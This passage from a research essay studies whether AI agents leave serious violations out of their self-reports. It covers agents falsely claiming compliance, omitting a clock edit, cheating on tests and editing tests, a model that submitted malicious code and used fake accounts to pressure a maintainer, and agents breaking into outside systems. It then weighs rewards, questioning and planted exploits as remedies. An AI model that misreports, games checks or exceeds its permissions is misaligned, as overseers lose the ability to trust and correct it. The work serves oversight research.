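But the researchers wrote the decoy, put it in the model's instructions and told the model when to use it. The results therefore show that a model can follow such instructions and that self-report fine-tuning makes GPT-4.1 less likely to do so, but not that a model would come up with the tactic itself or learn it from a confession reward. The decoy was also false, since the model had no such objective, so a model that used it was giving a cover story rather than a partial report.

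The model that Li and colleagues trained had to disobey its instructions to be honest, and training reduced its general obedience to a developer's instructions from 72 to 61 percent. Some of the apparent gain in honesty may therefore come from a loss of obedience. Li and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it is the main cause.

### What agents report after breaking a rule

The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke rules without being told to do so or to keep it secret. Lee and colleagues built 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. The user had left, nobody with authority to lift the rule was available, and in one condition the software repeatedly prompted the agent to finish. The best an honest agent could do was leave the task unfinished and explain why.

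Lee and colleagues sampled 178 violations by 12 openly available models, from tasks in which the agent broke the rule only when the software urged it to. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted the agents' final reports.

| What the final report did | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that the agent had complied | 60 | 34% |
| Described the act without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
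| Disclosed the violation with a justification | 43 | 24% |
| Disclosed the violation | 24 | 13% |
| Left the violation out | 2 | 1% |

Only two reports omitted the violation entirely. When these agents misled the user, they usually made a false statement or described the violation mildly. In one case, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, notifying more than 6,000 email subscribers. Its report then listed the update as a draft awaiting approval, which anyone with access to the log could refute.

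However, the scenarios gave the agent little room to omit the violation from its report. The agent broke the rule by doing what the user had asked for, such as releasing a payment, so a report that didn't mention the payment would have looked like a failure to do the job. The coding agent's edit to the clock was an extra step that the engineer hadn't asked about, so a report could leave it out without looking unfinished.

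The 49 reports that described the act but not the violation are closer to selective disclosure. Each accurately described what the agent did but left out the most important fact, that the act wasn't allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol's remark about a "calibration expectation" similarly disclosed the act but hid its significance. Counting the 49 reports as disclosures would raise the disclosure rate from 38 to 65 percent.

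Mild descriptions can be hard to distinguish from false claims. One agent released a research grant that had only one of its two required signatures. It used a procedure that it had already noted was reserved for payments returned by a bank. In its report, it told the user that it had used "the on-account disbursement method as per the documentation". It named the method accurately, but the documentation didn't allow the method for this payment. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted 21 runs a second time, it put 18 of the final reports in the same category as before.

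The six models with the highest rates of rule-breaking disclosed the violation in 24 of 119 reports, with or without a justification, while the other six did so in 43 of 59. A developer who relies on reports will therefore get the least information from the models that most need monitoring. Some developers may have trained both obedience and candor better than others.

The study gives strong evidence that most of the agents knew the rule they broke, since they had written it down beforehand. But it didn't plant a separate minor violation, so it can't show whether agents would have disclosed selectively, admitting one violation and omitting the other.

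### Bias in what models expect of themselves

Even without any influence from a confession reward, a model might leave out its worst conduct because it has an inaccurate and flattering picture of how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) found evidence of this. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways on nine tests, covering exploits, lying under pressure and other conduct, and asked the same models to predict the results.

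The models predicted their own behavior poorly. Given only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behavior, where 0 means no relation and 1 is perfect. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers predicted each model's behavior about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The predictions seem to reflect a rough picture of how AI assistants behave in general, and little about how they differ from one another.

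Asking models about themselves made their answers more favorable. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact test questions. On a test of ability, where a high score is creditable, models gave themselves a higher score than they gave AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so they treat it as descriptive. The bias relative to measured behavior, which they had predicted in advance, was also in the favorable direction.

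These are predictions about future behavior. An agent that reports on a finished task can read the whole episode in its context, so it needs much less self-knowledge. The bias could still affect the report where the agent has to use judgment, for example in deciding whether moving the start of the clock was a violation or a reasonable choice.

Blandfort and Pawar can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting. On one test, models almost uniformly denied harmful behavior when asked about themselves but gave varied and partly accurate answers about AI agents in general, which looks like reluctance to say something incriminating. But Blandfort and Pawar also used a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list are true, so they never admit to a particular one. This revealed nothing that direct questions had missed,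 which is some evidence that the models had no better self-knowledge to hide.

A tester who finds that models omit serious violations needs to rule out a general bias toward flattering self-reports. Comparing episodes with and without a minor violation, such as missing comments, helps to do this. A general bias would make models admit serious violations less often in both kinds of episode, and wouldn't obviously have a larger effect when there was also a minor violation to confess.

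### Reports about broken tests

If models used small disclosures as cover, they might report a flaw in a task while exploiting it. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, created an opportunity for this by giving eight models nine programming problems with defective tests that rejected some correct solutions. A model could solve the problem properly, cheat by writing in the expected answers or editing the test files, or, in some conditions, use a tool to report the defect to an independent authority.

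| What the model had | Episodes with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither a reporting tool nor a written policy against cheating | 23.6% |
| The reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| The policy only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

Of the 154 reports that models sent, 152 (98.7 percent) came from episodes without cheating. The other two came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro when it had the tool but no policy.

Each condition had 360 episodes. When models had only the tool, they cheated in about 54 episodes and sent a report in 2 of those. When they also had the policy, they cheated in 19 episodes and sent no report in any of them. Models that cheated therefore almost never sent a report of any kind, which counts against the cover pattern in this setting.

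There are good reasons to expect cover to be rare here. A report about a defective test gives someone a reason to examine that test, and therefore how the model passed it, whereas an admission about missing comments directs attention elsewhere. The reports also concerned faults in the task, so a model that sent one wasn't confessing to anything it had done. The instructions presented reporting and gaming as alternatives, since they said that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests".

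Across Gomez's 1,800 episodes, another language model found some concern about the tests in the reasoning or code comments of 797 episodes, but in the final answers of only 213. A final answer that doesn't mention a problem is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't notice it. Failing to mention a defective test isn't a violation in itself, but the same gap between noticing and reporting would matter if the model left out an exploit.

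### Incidents in 2026

The most serious misconduct is hard to provoke in a small experiment, so incidents are valuable. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that were outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case AISI (2026) describes, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

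Anthropic's summary of its assessment and AISI's account of the incident describe what the model did, but neither describes a report in which it admitted a small lapse and left out a larger one. The incident is more useful as evidence about what a model knows. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers.

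The model's answer to a direct question suggests that it had not made an honest mistake, but a tester who read only its reasoning during the attack might conclude that it had, and that it had nothing serious to report. Neither the answer nor the reasoning settles what the model believed when it acted. Still, a tester who wants to establish that a model knew about a violation should ask it separately and not accept the justification it gave at the time.

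The other incidents of 2026 involve complete silence more than partial admission. Gomez recounts that agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test were given tasks that were impossible as configured. Instead of reporting the defects, they looked for workarounds and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, a model invented historical figures and admitted it only when someone asked. Neither account mentions the models confessing to a smaller fault in the meantime, so neither documents selective disclosure.

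## Rewards, penalties and questions meant to draw out the rest

A developer can remove a model's reason to disclose selectively without first catching it doing so. Omission benefits the model when dL is smaller than uK, so the developer can change the amounts at stake or ask questions that change the probabilities. American prosecutors have long used similar methods on companies that fix prices.

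### A bonus for the worst thing confessed

The LessWrong commenter who worked out the incentive to omit tampering also suggested a fix, a large bonus for the worst accurate thing that a model confesses. Call the bonus B, and suppose the judge pays it only when it accepts the admission. If L and K are both 1, a model that admits tampering earns 1 + B with probability 1 − u and nothing otherwise. A model that omits it earns 1 − d on average. Disclosure therefore earns more when

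(1 − u)(1 + B) > 1 − d.

If the judge detects 0.1 percent of omissions and rejects 5 percent of true admissions, a bonus of about 0.05 is enough. If it rejects half of true admissions, the bonus has to be about 1, as much as a perfect confession earns by itself. The bonus has to be about 4 if the judge rejects 80 percent, and about 99 if it rejects 99 percent. The commenter thought the method would probably work for anything the judge has more than a 20 percent chance of understanding. That should cover most blatant exploits, but maybe not sandbagging on tasks without clear right answers.

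Increasing the reward for completeness doesn't have the same effect. A judge with information only about the coding agent's missing comments already gives a confession that admits them full marks for completeness, however many points the developer assigns to it. The bonus can still rise, because it depends on how serious the admitted violation is.

The bonus has to rise steeply enough with the severity of the exploit, though. Suppose a generous judge pays a bonus of 0.5 for admitting the missing comments. With the same d and u for the clock, admitting the clock as well must earn a bonus of at least 0.58, or the agent does better to admit only the comments. So the judge has to see that the edited clock is worse, which gives the agent a reason to explain why the edit matters. A remark as vague as GPT-5.6 Sol's "calibration expectation" would earn very little.

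A large bonus can also reward false confessions. An innocent model that reports nothing earns 1. If it invents a serious offense and the judge accepts the story with probability a, it earns a(1 + B) on average. With a bonus of 4, inventing an offense earns more than reporting nothing whenever the judge accepts more than 20 percent of such stories. But the developer needed a bonus of 4 because the judge accepted only 20 percent of true admissions. The bonus therefore favors honesty only if the judge accepts true admissions more often than false ones. The judge can check a confessed edit to a timing script against the file's history. Sandbagging needs a larger bonus because the main evidence is the model's own account, which makes true admissions hard to confirm, but the judge may accept an invented account just as readily.

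A model could also commit a real offense in order to confess it. It could choose one that is serious and easy to prove, such as deleting the tests, so that almost any bonus for confessing would leave it better off. If the developer uses the confession score to adjust only how the model writes its confession, the score doesn't directly encourage misconduct in the main task, but a model that planned ahead could still see the advantage. EPA's Audit Policy guards against the same strategy by making companies pay back what they saved by breaking the rules, but OpenAI's method lets the model keep the reward for its main answer.

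### A heavy penalty for leaving something out

OpenAI's researchers replied to the commenter that they were shaping the reward in the other direction. They want to heavily penalize any confession that omits any form of tampering or any judgment call. They are also exploring ways to strengthen the judge, such as by giving it more computing power than the model it judges.

The penalty raises L, and admitting the tampering earns more only when L exceeds (u ÷ d) × K. The table compares this threshold with the bonus needed if L and K stayed at 1.

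| Detection probability (d) | Rejection probability (u) | Bonus needed | Omission penalty needed, as a multiple of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.05 | 50 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.04 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 4.0 | 800 |
| 1% | 80% | 3.95 | 80 |
| 10% | 80% | 3.5 | 8 |

If the judge detects omissions ten times as often, the penalty can be a tenth as large, while the bonus needed hardly changes. So it makes sense for OpenAI to combine the penalty with a stronger judge. A developer who can't improve detection but can make the judge better at following explanations would gain more from the bonus.

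A very rare penalty is hard to learn from. If the judge notices one omission in a thousand, there is a 37 percent chance that a thousand omissions will bring no penalty. During that stretch of training, the model's only feedback would be a slightly better score for omission. The penalty also falls on a model that never noticed its own violation, which may teach it to check its work more carefully or merely to confess to more things.

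The easiest way for a model to avoid the penalty is to confess to more things. Suppose it loses 50 points for an omission the judge notices and 1 point for an admission the judge rejects, and the judge rejects 1 percent of harmless entries. Listing an item then raises its expected score if there is more than a 0.02 percent chance that the judge would have called the item missing. A model trained this way might mention every rounded number and every variable name it chose, and list the edited clock at number 43 of 60, by which point the engineer would probably have stopped reading.

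Such a list is still more useful than the coding agent's original two sentences because it includes the violation, though the difficulty now is getting a person to notice it. A second model can find the worst item by comparing 60 entries, which is much easier than searching the whole episode for a violation that nobody mentioned.

### Asking about each kind of violation

In OpenAI's method, the model writes its own list of objectives, so it can leave out one that would reveal a violation. The developer could write the list instead. After the route-planning task, the questions might include whether the agent changed any file that tests, times or scores the result, and whether it performed worse than it could have. Finally, the agent would have to state that it knows of no other violation.

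An agent can no longer hide the edited clock with two true sentences. It has to admit the edit or falsely deny it. The judge also learns from the question where to look, which raises d, and that such edits matter, which lowers u. OpenAI's argument that honesty is easier than an elaborate lie applies much better here, because the easy partial report is no longer available.

This works only for violations that somebody thought to ask about. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that a model might answer their questions honestly but not disclose violations they didn't know to ask about. They think the chain of thought is a better place to find unexpected misconduct. In Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency… Where Do Things Stand?* (2019), the antitrust lawyer Tara Reinhart describes similar behavior among employees of price-fixing companies. She writes that some stay silent about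 dealings with competitors unless someone asks about them specifically. Others confirm only what business records or phone logs already show, often believing that the rest will stay hidden.

The model also learns from a fixed list what the judge is likely to check. If the questions cover test files but not timing scripts, the model learns that an edit to a timing script is safer to omit. This removes some of the uncertainty that made honesty the better policy in Roger's examples.

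The closing statement is meant to cover whatever the list misses. It turns every known omission into a falsehood, but the judge must still find the omitted violation to show that the statement is false. For a violation outside the list, d is therefore unchanged. The statement would help if models were much more reluctant to assert something false than to leave something out. But a third of the final reports in the workplace scenarios that Lee and colleagues tested falsely claimed compliance, so a developer shouldn't count on that reluctance.

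Written assurances are more useful against companies. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2017) required a company seeking immunity to report "with candor and completeness". The company also had to state that it had promptly ended its part in the offense and hadn't been the leader, and to prove both statements. The department has since rescinded that text. Its *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy* (2025) lists a policy from March 2024 and a set of answers from January 2023.

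A model's closing statement lacks two safeguards that apply when a company seeks immunity for its part in a conspiracy. The company can produce evidence about when it left the conspiracy, and the department could revoke immunity later if something the company said turned out to be false.

### Asking again

Another LessWrong commenter proposed asking for a second confession about anything the first one omitted, then a third about anything the second omitted, and so on. The commenter asked what would have to be true of a model for these repeated confessions to make the chance of a hidden violation arbitrarily small.

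Repeated requests help only if each one gives the model a fresh chance to tell the truth. If each request independently drew out half of the remaining omissions, five requests would leave about 3 percent of them. But suppose that only 60 percent of omissions are careless, and the model leaves out the other 40 percent every time because the judge never notices them. Five requests would then leave 42 percent, and further requests would never bring that below 40 percent. Repetition can recover what the model forgot to mention, but it doesn't change the incentive to omit something, because the same judge scores each new answer with the same d and u.

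Late admissions are also hard to score. If the developer lowers the first confession's score when the second one adds something, the model has a reason to insist that the first was complete. If the developer rewards the second confession without lowering the first one's score, the model loses nothing by withholding a violation at first, and might gain by spreading its admissions over several rounds. Giving the same total for a violation no matter when the model admits it would avoid penalizing late admissions, but it would also give the model no reason to be complete the first time.

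The same commenter suggested training two models to write first confessions, one honest and one trying to deceive, and a third to tell their confessions apart. If the third model kept flagging the honest one as hiding something, a person would investigate closely. This could raise d, because the third model would practice detecting deliberate deception. But it would learn only about the kinds of deception the deceptive model had found, and a person would still have to settle disputed cases.

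Repeated questions may also produce false admissions, since asking what else went wrong suggests that something did. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they know facts they usually withhold or contradict, so the researchers did not have to build a dishonest model for the experiment.

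After a model answered a question on one of these subjects, Casademunt and colleagues asked it whether it had made "any factually inaccurate or biased statements". They compared its confessions with a separate check of its answers against known facts. An answer counted as truthful if it scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, mentioned more than half of the facts and contradicted none. It counted as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned at most half of the facts.

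The question worked for Qwen3-32B, but it tended to draw more false confessions than another method, in which Casademunt and colleagues showed the model its own answer as if a different model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. The model's verdicts were nearly as good as those of GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these topics. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did much worse when asked to confess. It confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so trusting its confessions would have been worse than ignoring them. It is only a guess, but a model trained to treat the official account as correct may classify true answers as biased.

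These results bear only indirectly on omission, because the question was about false and biased statements. A model that had left out most of the facts but stated nothing false could arguably answer no truthfully, so a developer who wants to learn about omissions has to ask about them.

Another part of the study shows that repeating a question can achieve little by itself. Casademunt and colleagues asked the models each of 90 questions ten times, starting afresh each time, and pooled the answers. Over ten attempts, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26 percent of the known facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it revealed 73 percent, so the original model evidently held many facts that ten requests failed to bring out. Each attempt repeated the same question, and asking for whatever the last answer had omitted might do better.

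### How cartel prosecutors ask for the rest

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice gives complete immunity to the first member that reports the cartel and meets the Division's conditions. A large company may belong to several cartels, so it can report one and keep another secret.

Hoffmann-La Roche, a Swiss drug maker, admitted to one cartel while hiding a larger one. *Fighting Cartels* (Hammond, 2000) describes how the company pleaded guilty in 1997 to fixing the price of citric acid, paid $14 million and agreed to cooperate. Prosecutors told the company they were also investigating vitamins, and interviewed two executives who worked in both businesses. The executives denied knowing of any vitamin cartel, while the company went on leading one. It later paid a $500 million fine, and both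 executives went to prison. Direct questions failed to expose the vitamin cartel, evidently because the company expected to gain more from it than it risked by lying.

*Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) explains that prosecutors ask every company they prosecute for collusion whether it is colluding over any other product. Lawyers call this general question the omnibus question. A company that denies colluding over another product may lose the chance of immunity for that product, and its employees may face charges of perjury or obstruction of justice.

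Since 1999, a reward and a penalty have backed up the question. Under Amnesty Plus, a company too late to get immunity for one cartel can report a second, pay no criminal fine for it, and get a larger discount on its fine for the first. In its 2017 answers, the Department of Justice based the discount mainly on the strength of the evidence and the size of the second cartel, and gave more credit if prosecutors would probably not have found that cartel themselves. A severity bonus for confessions could likewise be largest for violations that the judge is least likely to notice.

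Under Penalty Plus, a company that stays silent about another cartel faces a harsher sentence if prosecutors discover that cartel. The increase is smaller for a company that searched its records and missed it than for one that knew and said nothing. A judge model would have difficulty making that distinction because it would need evidence of what the confessing model knew.

*Leniency Programs in a Multimarket Setting* (Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg, 2007) models two firms that run two cartels together. Once an authority has convicted them over one cartel, Amnesty Plus makes them more willing to report the other, as prosecutors intend. Its effect on whether they report the first cartel is ambiguous, because a firm that reports one cartel now expects to lose both.

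Amnesty Plus can encourage or discourage reporting. In an invented example where it discourages reporting, each cartel carries a fine of 10. The smaller cartel earns each firm 5, and the authority has a 60 percent chance of finding it, so it loses money on average and the firms would like to report it. The main cartel is still worth keeping. But under Amnesty Plus, a firm convicted over the smaller cartel could cancel its fine by reporting the main one, so neither firm can safely report only the smaller.

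| Profit from the main cartel | Chance that the authority finds it | Reported without Amnesty Plus | Reported with Amnesty Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30% | The smaller cartel | Neither |
| 11 | 50% | The smaller cartel | Both |

In Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg's model, the first firm to report both cartels ends up with 0. When the main cartel is profitable and well hidden, saying nothing is worth 4.7 to each firm, so Amnesty Plus loses a report that prosecutors would otherwise have had. When the main cartel is less profitable and easier to find, saying nothing is worth −1.5, so Amnesty Plus brings in an additional report.

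Marx and colleagues reach almost the opposite result. In their model, the omnibus question makes firms more likely to report the first cartel but stops them from reporting the second. A convicted firm has to answer before it knows whether prosecutors have any evidence about the second product. The risk that they do looks small, so the firm denies a second cartel, and the denial rules out a later application for immunity. Because a conviction over one product makes a cartel in the other safer, firms may even form "sacrificial cartels" in minor products to confess to them. A modest extra fine for lying doesn't change this, though an unlimited one could.

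The two models differ because they describe different rules. Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg include the discount on the first fine, while Marx and colleagues leave it out, treat a denial as final, and assume that prosecutors are fairly unlikely to find evidence by themselves. Neither prediction comes from a count of real cartels, but together they suggest that a developer who demands a statement of completeness should let the AI model correct it later.

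The prosecutors' record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Reinhart reports that about half of the Antitrust Division's criminal cases start from an investigation of a different market. Some begin with a company's answer to a question, but others with seized evidence. The citric acid case began after a raid over another product turned up documents and tapes that mentioned citric acid.

Hammond attributes the success of the immunity program partly to certainty. Few companies came forward under the original 1978 version, which let prosecutors refuse them immunity. In 1993 the division made immunity automatic for qualifying companies that reported before any investigation began, and applications later rose more than tenfold. This change lowered u in the omission condition. But the division had also opened the program to companies already under investigation and protected their employees,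 and fines were rising steeply, so certainty alone can't explain the increase. Hammond adds that companies have little reason to report if they don't fear detection, which is the same condition with d close to zero.

A model reporting on its own work has no partner who might confess first, so it doesn't face the race that cartel members do. But a partial admission can still lead to questions that expose the rest. In the earlier example, the coding agent earned 0.989 by admitting only the missing comments and 0.941 by also admitting the clock edit. Suppose any admission now leads to further questions, which raise the chance of discovering an unreported clock edit from 0.1 percent to 6 percent. Admitting only the comments then earns 0.931, so full disclosure becomes the better choice.

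But if the judge had only a 3 percent chance of noticing the missing comments, the agent would earn 0.969 by admitting nothing and would avoid the questions. The developer can remove that advantage by asking the same questions after every confession, even one that admits nothing. The agent would then earn 0.912 by admitting nothing and would do best to admit both.

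## Checking a report against planted exploits and independent evidence

A developer who changes the rewards or the questions needs to know whether the model's reports have become more complete. To measure that, the developer needs a list of the model's actions from a source other than the model.

### Weighting violations by seriousness

Recall, or completeness, is the share of actual violations that a report includes. Severity-weighted recall weights each violation by its severity, then divides the total weight of the reported violations by the total weight of all violations.

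Suppose a model commits five violations with weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16.

| What the model confesses | Plain recall | Severity-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| The four small violations | 4/5 = 80% | 4/20 = 20% |
| The serious violation only | 1/5 = 20% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% |

The tester should fix the weights before reading any reports, because the choice of weights affects the score. If the serious violation had a weight of 4 instead of 16, a confession to only the four small ones would score 50 percent.

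A model can still raise its weighted recall by breaking more minor rules and admitting it. With weights of 1 for the missing comments and 16 for the edited clock, the coding agent's report has a weighted recall of 1/17, or 6 percent. Eight more admitted breaches of style rules would raise it to 9/25, or 36 percent, even though the report would still omit the edited clock. To guard against this, a tester can record the most serious violation that each report omits, or calculate recall separately for each level of seriousness. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, does the latter, separating critical flaws from minor ones.

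Every version of recall requires a complete list of violations, which nobody has for most real work. A list of known faults is a poor substitute because it contains only what somebody has found. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used 40 code changes that had introduced security flaws at one organization. Outside researchers seeking bounties, hired testers and the organization's own engineers had found the flaws, and each group tends to find some kinds more than others. A reviewer could find every flaw on such a list and still miss a kind that all three groups overlook.

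### Planting an exploit

A tester can get a reliable list by creating the opportunity for the violation. A planted exploit is a loophole that the tester puts into a task on purpose, and it makes a report checkable in four steps:

1. The tester builds the loophole and gives the model a rule that forbids using it.
2. Software outside the model's reach records whether the model uses it.
3. The model finishes the task and writes a report.
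4. The tester compares the report with the recording.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, developed a general way to plant exploits and record when a model uses them. They took 21 text games, such as Wordle, Sudoku and Tower of Hanoi, and gave the model a simulated file system alongside each game. In some games, a hidden file contains the answer. In others, the game has a bug that the model can find by reading the code. The Tower of Hanoi bug allows a player to put a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the model can find a file with its opponent's instructions, or one that lets it add text to what the opponent sees. Because Roth and colleagues know which actions use each exploit, the software can flag those actions without a judge.

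They tested 12 models, with three games in each run.

| Planted exploit | Average share of runs in which models used it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the hidden answer | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Using a bug in the game | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Adding text to what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The average across the four types was 17.2 percent. In separate experiments with five of the models, most used exploits more often as the games got harder, and an explicit ban on hacking reduced the rate but didn't bring it to zero.

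Roth and colleagues didn't ask the models for reports. A request for one would be easy to add, but their standard instructions don't forbid reading other files, so a model that opened the hidden answer might not treat that as something to report. They acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. Repeated use is better evidence of intent. In ten-game runs of Wordle, a model that used the exploit once almost always used it again.

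To meet the standard of proof for selective disclosure, a tester would have to plant a minor and a serious exploit and collect reports from runs in which a model used both. If a model used the two independently, at the average rates for hidden answers and bugs, it would use both in 4.4 percent of runs, and the tester would need about 2,300 runs to collect 100 such reports. Harder games should reduce the number of runs needed.

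### Asking for a report after a known violation

Ghosh (2026) asked for reports in *Truthgate*. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a public collection of programming problems whose visible tests contradict the specification, so passing the tests requires cheating.

Three Claude 5.5 models cheated in 55 episodes, each time by writing a special case into the program to satisfy the faulty test. When Ghosh then asked for a final report that included anything the user should know, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus hadn't mentioned it in any of their 52 cheating episodes. They had mostly written no visible text, so their silence is only weak evidence that they wanted to hide anything.

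This is good evidence that these models disclose this kind of exploit when asked an open question. It is much weaker evidence about selective disclosure, because the tasks included no separate minor violation that the models could admit instead.

A log of the agents' actions also showed that in at least one cheating episode, Sonnet changed the failing test to make it pass, ran it, and restored the original before writing its special case. The final files contained no trace of this violation. The count of 55 covers only the special cases, so it doesn't establish whether Sonnet also reported the temporary edit. A tester who checks for only one violation can easily count a partial report as complete.

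### Training honesty on planted exploits

Developers could also use planted exploits in training. A LessWrong commenter suggested building tasks with subtle ways to cheat and rewarding models for reporting that they had used them. Since the developer would know about each loophole in advance, the judge could reward honesty about cheats it would otherwise have missed. Ideally, the model would learn to volunteer exploits that nobody had planted as well.

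The condition for when omission pays gives a rough idea of how many plants this would take. Let q be the share of violations that involve a planted exploit. Assume that the judge always notices when a report omits a planted exploit and always accepts an admission of one, and that for other exploits it notices 0.1 percent of omissions and rejects 5 percent of true admissions. With equal penalties, a model that can't tell the two kinds apart does better to admit everything if

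q + 0.001(1 − q) > 0.05(1 − q).

This holds when q is above 4.7 percent, so about one planted exploit in every 20 violations would be enough to make honesty the better policy. But if the model recognizes 90 percent of the plants and never mistakes an ordinary exploit for one, about a third of all violations would have to involve plants. If it recognizes every plant, no number of them will change what it reports about ordinary exploits.

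Another participant in the discussion raised the problem that the training has to generalize from the tasks the developer built to the ones that matter, and may fail to because the model has recognized the traps. The participant thought this was plausibly a big problem with models that scheme competently, but was unsure about less capable ones. Honesty might generalize widely, as following instructions does, or the model might learn to be honest only when it suspects a test.

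Ghosh's experiments give a little evidence on whether models notice such traps. A model remarked that the task looked like a test in only one of 570 transcripts from the ordinary condition, but the models' reasoning was hidden, so they may have noticed more often. Ghosh also gave Sonnet a tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks with the tool available and 6 of 60 without it. It never used the tool to write a cheat, so in this setting it didn't save its cheating for the tool it had been told was unrecorded. A more suspicious model might not believe the description.

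### Estimating what nobody reported

Planted exploits can't reveal how many other violations a model committed. Ecologists face a similar problem when counting the fish in a lake, so they catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspection, where two reviewers take the place of the two catches.

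Suppose that two people independently review a model's work. One finds 12 violations, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of all violations, then 10 is half of the total:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different violations, which leaves about four of the estimated 20 undetected. A confession that listed all 16 would be an estimated 80 percent complete.

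The estimate is sensitive to the number of violations in common. With five instead of six, it would be 24, and with seven it would be about 17. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), engineers use such estimates to decide whether to continue an inspection, but need at least four inspectors to get suitable estimates.

More reviewers won't help if they all miss the same things. The method assumes that every violation is equally easy to find. Suppose the 20 violations in the example are all minor, and the model also committed five serious ones that neither reviewer can recognize. The reviewers' lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 20 when the true number is 25. If each minor violation has a weight of 1 and each serious one a weight of 16, the total weight is 100, and the reviewers have found 16. The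 tester would believe that the reviewers had found 80 percent of the violations, but their severity-weighted recall would be 16 percent.

Giving each reviewer a 10 percent chance of finding each serious violation improves the estimate only slightly, to about 22.

Reviewers sometimes catch serious faults more often than minor ones. In *PRISM*, human reviewers found 31 percent of critical flaws in scientific papers and 25 percent of minor ones, while an AI system called Reviewer2 found 64 and 47 percent. This is a good reason not to assume the estimate always fails in the worst way. Still, most flaws in papers are probably honest mistakes, whereas a successful exploit has already got past one grader.

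Language models also tend to stop reviewing after finding a few faults. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of security flaws in C programs when each file contained one, but only 39 percent when each contained nine. If two such reviewers stopped after finding the same three of nine flaws, the estimated total would be 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 3, and the tester would conclude that nothing was missing.

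A model's confession is a poor substitute for a second reviewer because the model has a reason to admit what the judge will find. Suppose a judge finds 10 of 20 violations, and a selective model has predicted this and confesses to 8 of those 10. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 10 × 8 ÷ 8 = 10, which suggests that the judge found everything. The better the model predicts the judge, the more reassuring this estimate becomes. Comparing the two lists is still useful because the two violations that the judge found and the model left out prove that the confession is incomplete.

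### Starting from the records

Financial auditors look for debts missing from a company's accounts by starting with outside records, such as suppliers' invoices, delivery notes and payments made after the end of the year, and checking whether each has an entry in the accounts. To check whether recorded debts are real, they pick entries from the accounts and look for the documents behind them, but this won't reveal a debt the company left out.

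Most methods for checking AI reports start from the report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in 435 reports by coding agents against records of the agents' work. The reports came from real conversations with developers, and 37 percent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The researchers also studied a case in which an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported that it was done.

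That is a valuable check on accuracy, but the coding agent's report about the route-planning program would pass it because both statements in the report are true.

To check a report for completeness, the engineer would start with the project's history, list each file the agent changed and each command it ran, and look for an explanation of each in the report. The report would not explain the change to the timing script, so the engineer would know to ask about it. Smyth and colleagues did a similar check when they compared agents' reports with a log of the files the agents had opened.

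An agent may take hundreds of actions, and a useful report can't mention them all, so the tester needs rules for which actions require an explanation. These might include changing a test, reading files outside the project or trying to use the network. Like a fixed list of questions, the rules cover only the kinds of violation that somebody thought of, but the model doesn't choose which actions the tester checks.

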